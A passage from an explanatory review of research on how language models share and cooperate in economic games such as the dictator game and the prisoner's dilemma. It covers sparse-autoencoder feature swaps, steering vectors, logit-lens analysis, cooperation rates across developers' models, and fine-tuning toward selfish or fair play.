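Comparing checkpoints examines only a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues looked at what changes inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when its prompt contains the word "generous" instead of "selfish".

As the model reads a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Zhang and colleagues recorded these at the end of the two prompts and subtracted one from the other in each layer:

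δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

Here h is a layer's activations, and δ is the difference the single word makes. The raw numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that makes a model's activations easier to interpret by rewriting them as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable idea. Each feature has a direction d, and the product δ · d measures how much of the difference in activations between the prompts, δ, lies along that direction. Zhang and colleagues kept features that scored highly, with the same sign, in all nine of their prompt pairs. They then selected the top 2,048, about 0.024 percent of the dictionary.

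To find out what these features do elsewhere, they ran the model on 180 benchmark questions. They labelled 328 features "System 2" because these were relatively more active on mathematics and other multi-step reasoning. They labelled another 327 "System 1" because these were relatively more active on judgments about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. The names come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

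Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the gift or merely correlate with it. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. They changed nothing else about the prompt or the model.

| Features swapped to their selfish values | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 points |
| System 1 | 1.0 point |
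| Random unclassified features, same number | 0.6 points |

Average giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts (49.1 against 22.1 percent). The 328 deliberation-linked features account for about 38 percent of that gap when their selfish values are put into the generous prompt. The opposite swap raised giving.

The same group of features can lower or raise a gift, depending on the direction of the swap, so the label "System 2" doesn't mean that reasoning makes the model generous. The model also answered immediately in all of these tests, and the reasoning models in the previous section usually gave less.

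Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the System 1 and System 2 features into a steering vector, a direction that can push the model's activations one way or the other. In each layer,

h′ = h + α × f

where f is the vector and α sets the strength and direction of the push. They applied it to the neutral prompt. A positive α moved gifts toward half and a negative α moved them toward zero.

The vector came from the dictator game alone, but positive steering also raised ultimatum offers and contributions to a public good, and negative steering lowered them. As the sender in a trust game, the model sent 16 percent without steering, 43 percent with positive steering and 3 percent with negative steering.

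Positive steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as an ultimatum responder. Demanding more is not generous, so the vector may represent equal splits better than it represents kindness.

The vector may instead partly represent larger numbers. In all of these prompts, a larger answer is the more generous or more equal one, and some of the selected features directly promote words such as "zero" or "50". Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, and steering barely changed the answers. But a puzzle has one correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a free choice. A stronger check would be to ask the model how much it keeps. If the vector represents generosity, positive steering should lower that number.

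Other researchers have changed how much models share by altering their internal activations. Cook and colleagues used control vectors, also called steering vectors, to move models toward maximizing their payoffs. Johnathan Sun and Andrew Zhang (2026) found that a vector for altruism increased prosocial play in six games, and that steering toward altruism worked better than steering away from it. If this holds for other models, it may be easier to make a model more generous than less generous.

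### Cooperation tied to a word

The most detailed account of where such behavior arises inside a model comes from a study of the prisoner's dilemma. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave every model a selfish instruction to "maximize your own cumulative payoff over many rounds". Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0.

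When they had to answer with a single word, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen models cooperated in all 50 rounds of every game against copies of themselves. Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2 percent of the time.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant cooperation as a failure to play the equilibrium, which is mutual defection in a single round. But the prompts they print don't announce a last round, and two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting. A selfish player might therefore cooperate with a partner who does the same. The large models did switch to defection against Llama-3-8B, so their constant cooperation in other games is not clear evidence of residual generosity.

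It isn't good evidence of strategy either, because it depended on the words used for the two actions. The table shows cooperation rates for three versions of the game. The first is the original. The second omits the game's name and uses payoffs of 1, 3, 7 and 11 points instead of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The third also replaces "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

| Model | Named game | Unnamed, same action words | Unnamed, "Circle" and "Square" |
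|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

Renaming the actions halved the large models' cooperation, which neither a preference for equal payoffs nor a desire to earn more explains. Llama-3-8B's selfishness was just as dependent on wording, since it disappeared when the prompt no longer named the game.

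Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to see how the choice forms. This technique applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, giving a rough estimate of the likely answer at that point. In Llama-3-8B, defection was the more likely answer through the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent near the end, before falling to 39 percent at the last layer. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late rise but finished at 82 percent, and Qwen2.5-72B finished at 59 percent.

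The paper matches these final values to how the models play when they reason step by step, but its results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest final value but almost always defected when it reasoned. The values better fit the one-word answers, where the two models with final values above 50 percent were the ones that cooperated.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could also control the choice in Llama-3-8B by fixing the activations along a single direction in one layer at a chosen value. Raising that value increased the probability of cooperating from 0 to 93 percent. However, when they repeated their extraction procedure on new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction, and fixing the activations along it in the same way had little effect. A direction that controls a choice therefore may not be the model's own representation of cooperation.

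### What steering can't show about origins

Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that certain features affect how much a model gives. Because they tested only one finished model, they can't show whether those features acquired this role in pretraining or post-training. Running the feature swap on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B would help. If it changed the base model's gifts just as much, that part of the mechanism would have existed before post-training.

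The steering tests also used neutral prompts, so they concern default behavior and don't explain why a model still gives 22 percent when the prompt calls it selfish. Applying negative steering under the selfish prompt could show whether the remaining gift disappears, but even this would identify only what sustains the gift, not what created it.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B and found that the probability of cooperating rose to about 99 percent and stayed there, without the late drop seen in the instruction-tuned version. They conclude that instruction tuning restrained a tendency that was already present, and suggest that the tendency comes from the cooperative tone of human writing.

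This fits the Llama/Tülu family in Liu and colleagues' experiment, whose base model contributed almost every time and whose later versions contributed far less. But a base model may output "Cooperate" because the word is listed first or is more common, regardless of the payoffs. The comparison also used an earlier set of prompts than the rest of the study. The comparison is evidence against the view that post-training created this response, but it is weak evidence about generosity.

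### Differences between developers

Training to be helpful is not enough to make models share. Chat models from different companies all go through some version of it, yet average cooperation in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates pool ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. The prompts stated the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history of play, and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F. The prompts didn't include a selfish goal, so the rates describe the models' default behavior.

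The two extremes also come from different experimental designs. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, with one trial for each combination. GPT-5 Nano also played against 15 other language models and itself.

Claude's cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. It cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. These figures imply an overall rate of about 71 percent against opponents who cooperated in three-quarters of rounds and about 27 percent against those who cooperated in a quarter. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so the two models differ greatly, but the size of the gap depends on whom they played.

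Cooperation also changed within companies, and in opposite directions:

| Company | Earlier model | Intermediate model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so OpenAI's decline doesn't extend to all of its newer models. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its four larger models about 70 percent. The benchmark's author, Felipe Affonso, suspects Anthropic's method of training models on written principles makes their behavior more consistent, but he says his data can't establish the cause. Companies also differ in pretraining data, model sizes and what they reward in training, and they publish few of these details.

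### Training a model to be selfish or fair

Researchers can test the influence of training more directly by choosing what a model learns. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Wei Lu, Daniel Chen and Christian Hansen fine-tuned models on small sets of synthetic examples, each following one of two rules. Under one rule, the player considered only its own payoff, while under the other it also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Training on each set moved the models' behavior toward that set's rule.

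A small amount of targeted training can change how selfishly a model plays. This makes it plausible that ordinary post-training does too, but doesn't show it, since developers' training data contain many other things. DeepSeekMath is a reason for caution, because its contributions nearly vanished after training meant to improve its mathematics.

Fine-tuning would also allow a sharper test of the agreeableness explanation. A researcher could train two copies of one base model on the same instructions, using fair and considerate example answers for the first and neutral ones for the second. Both copies would learn to follow instructions, so if the first gave more when both were told to care only about their own payoffs, the considerate examples would be the likely cause.
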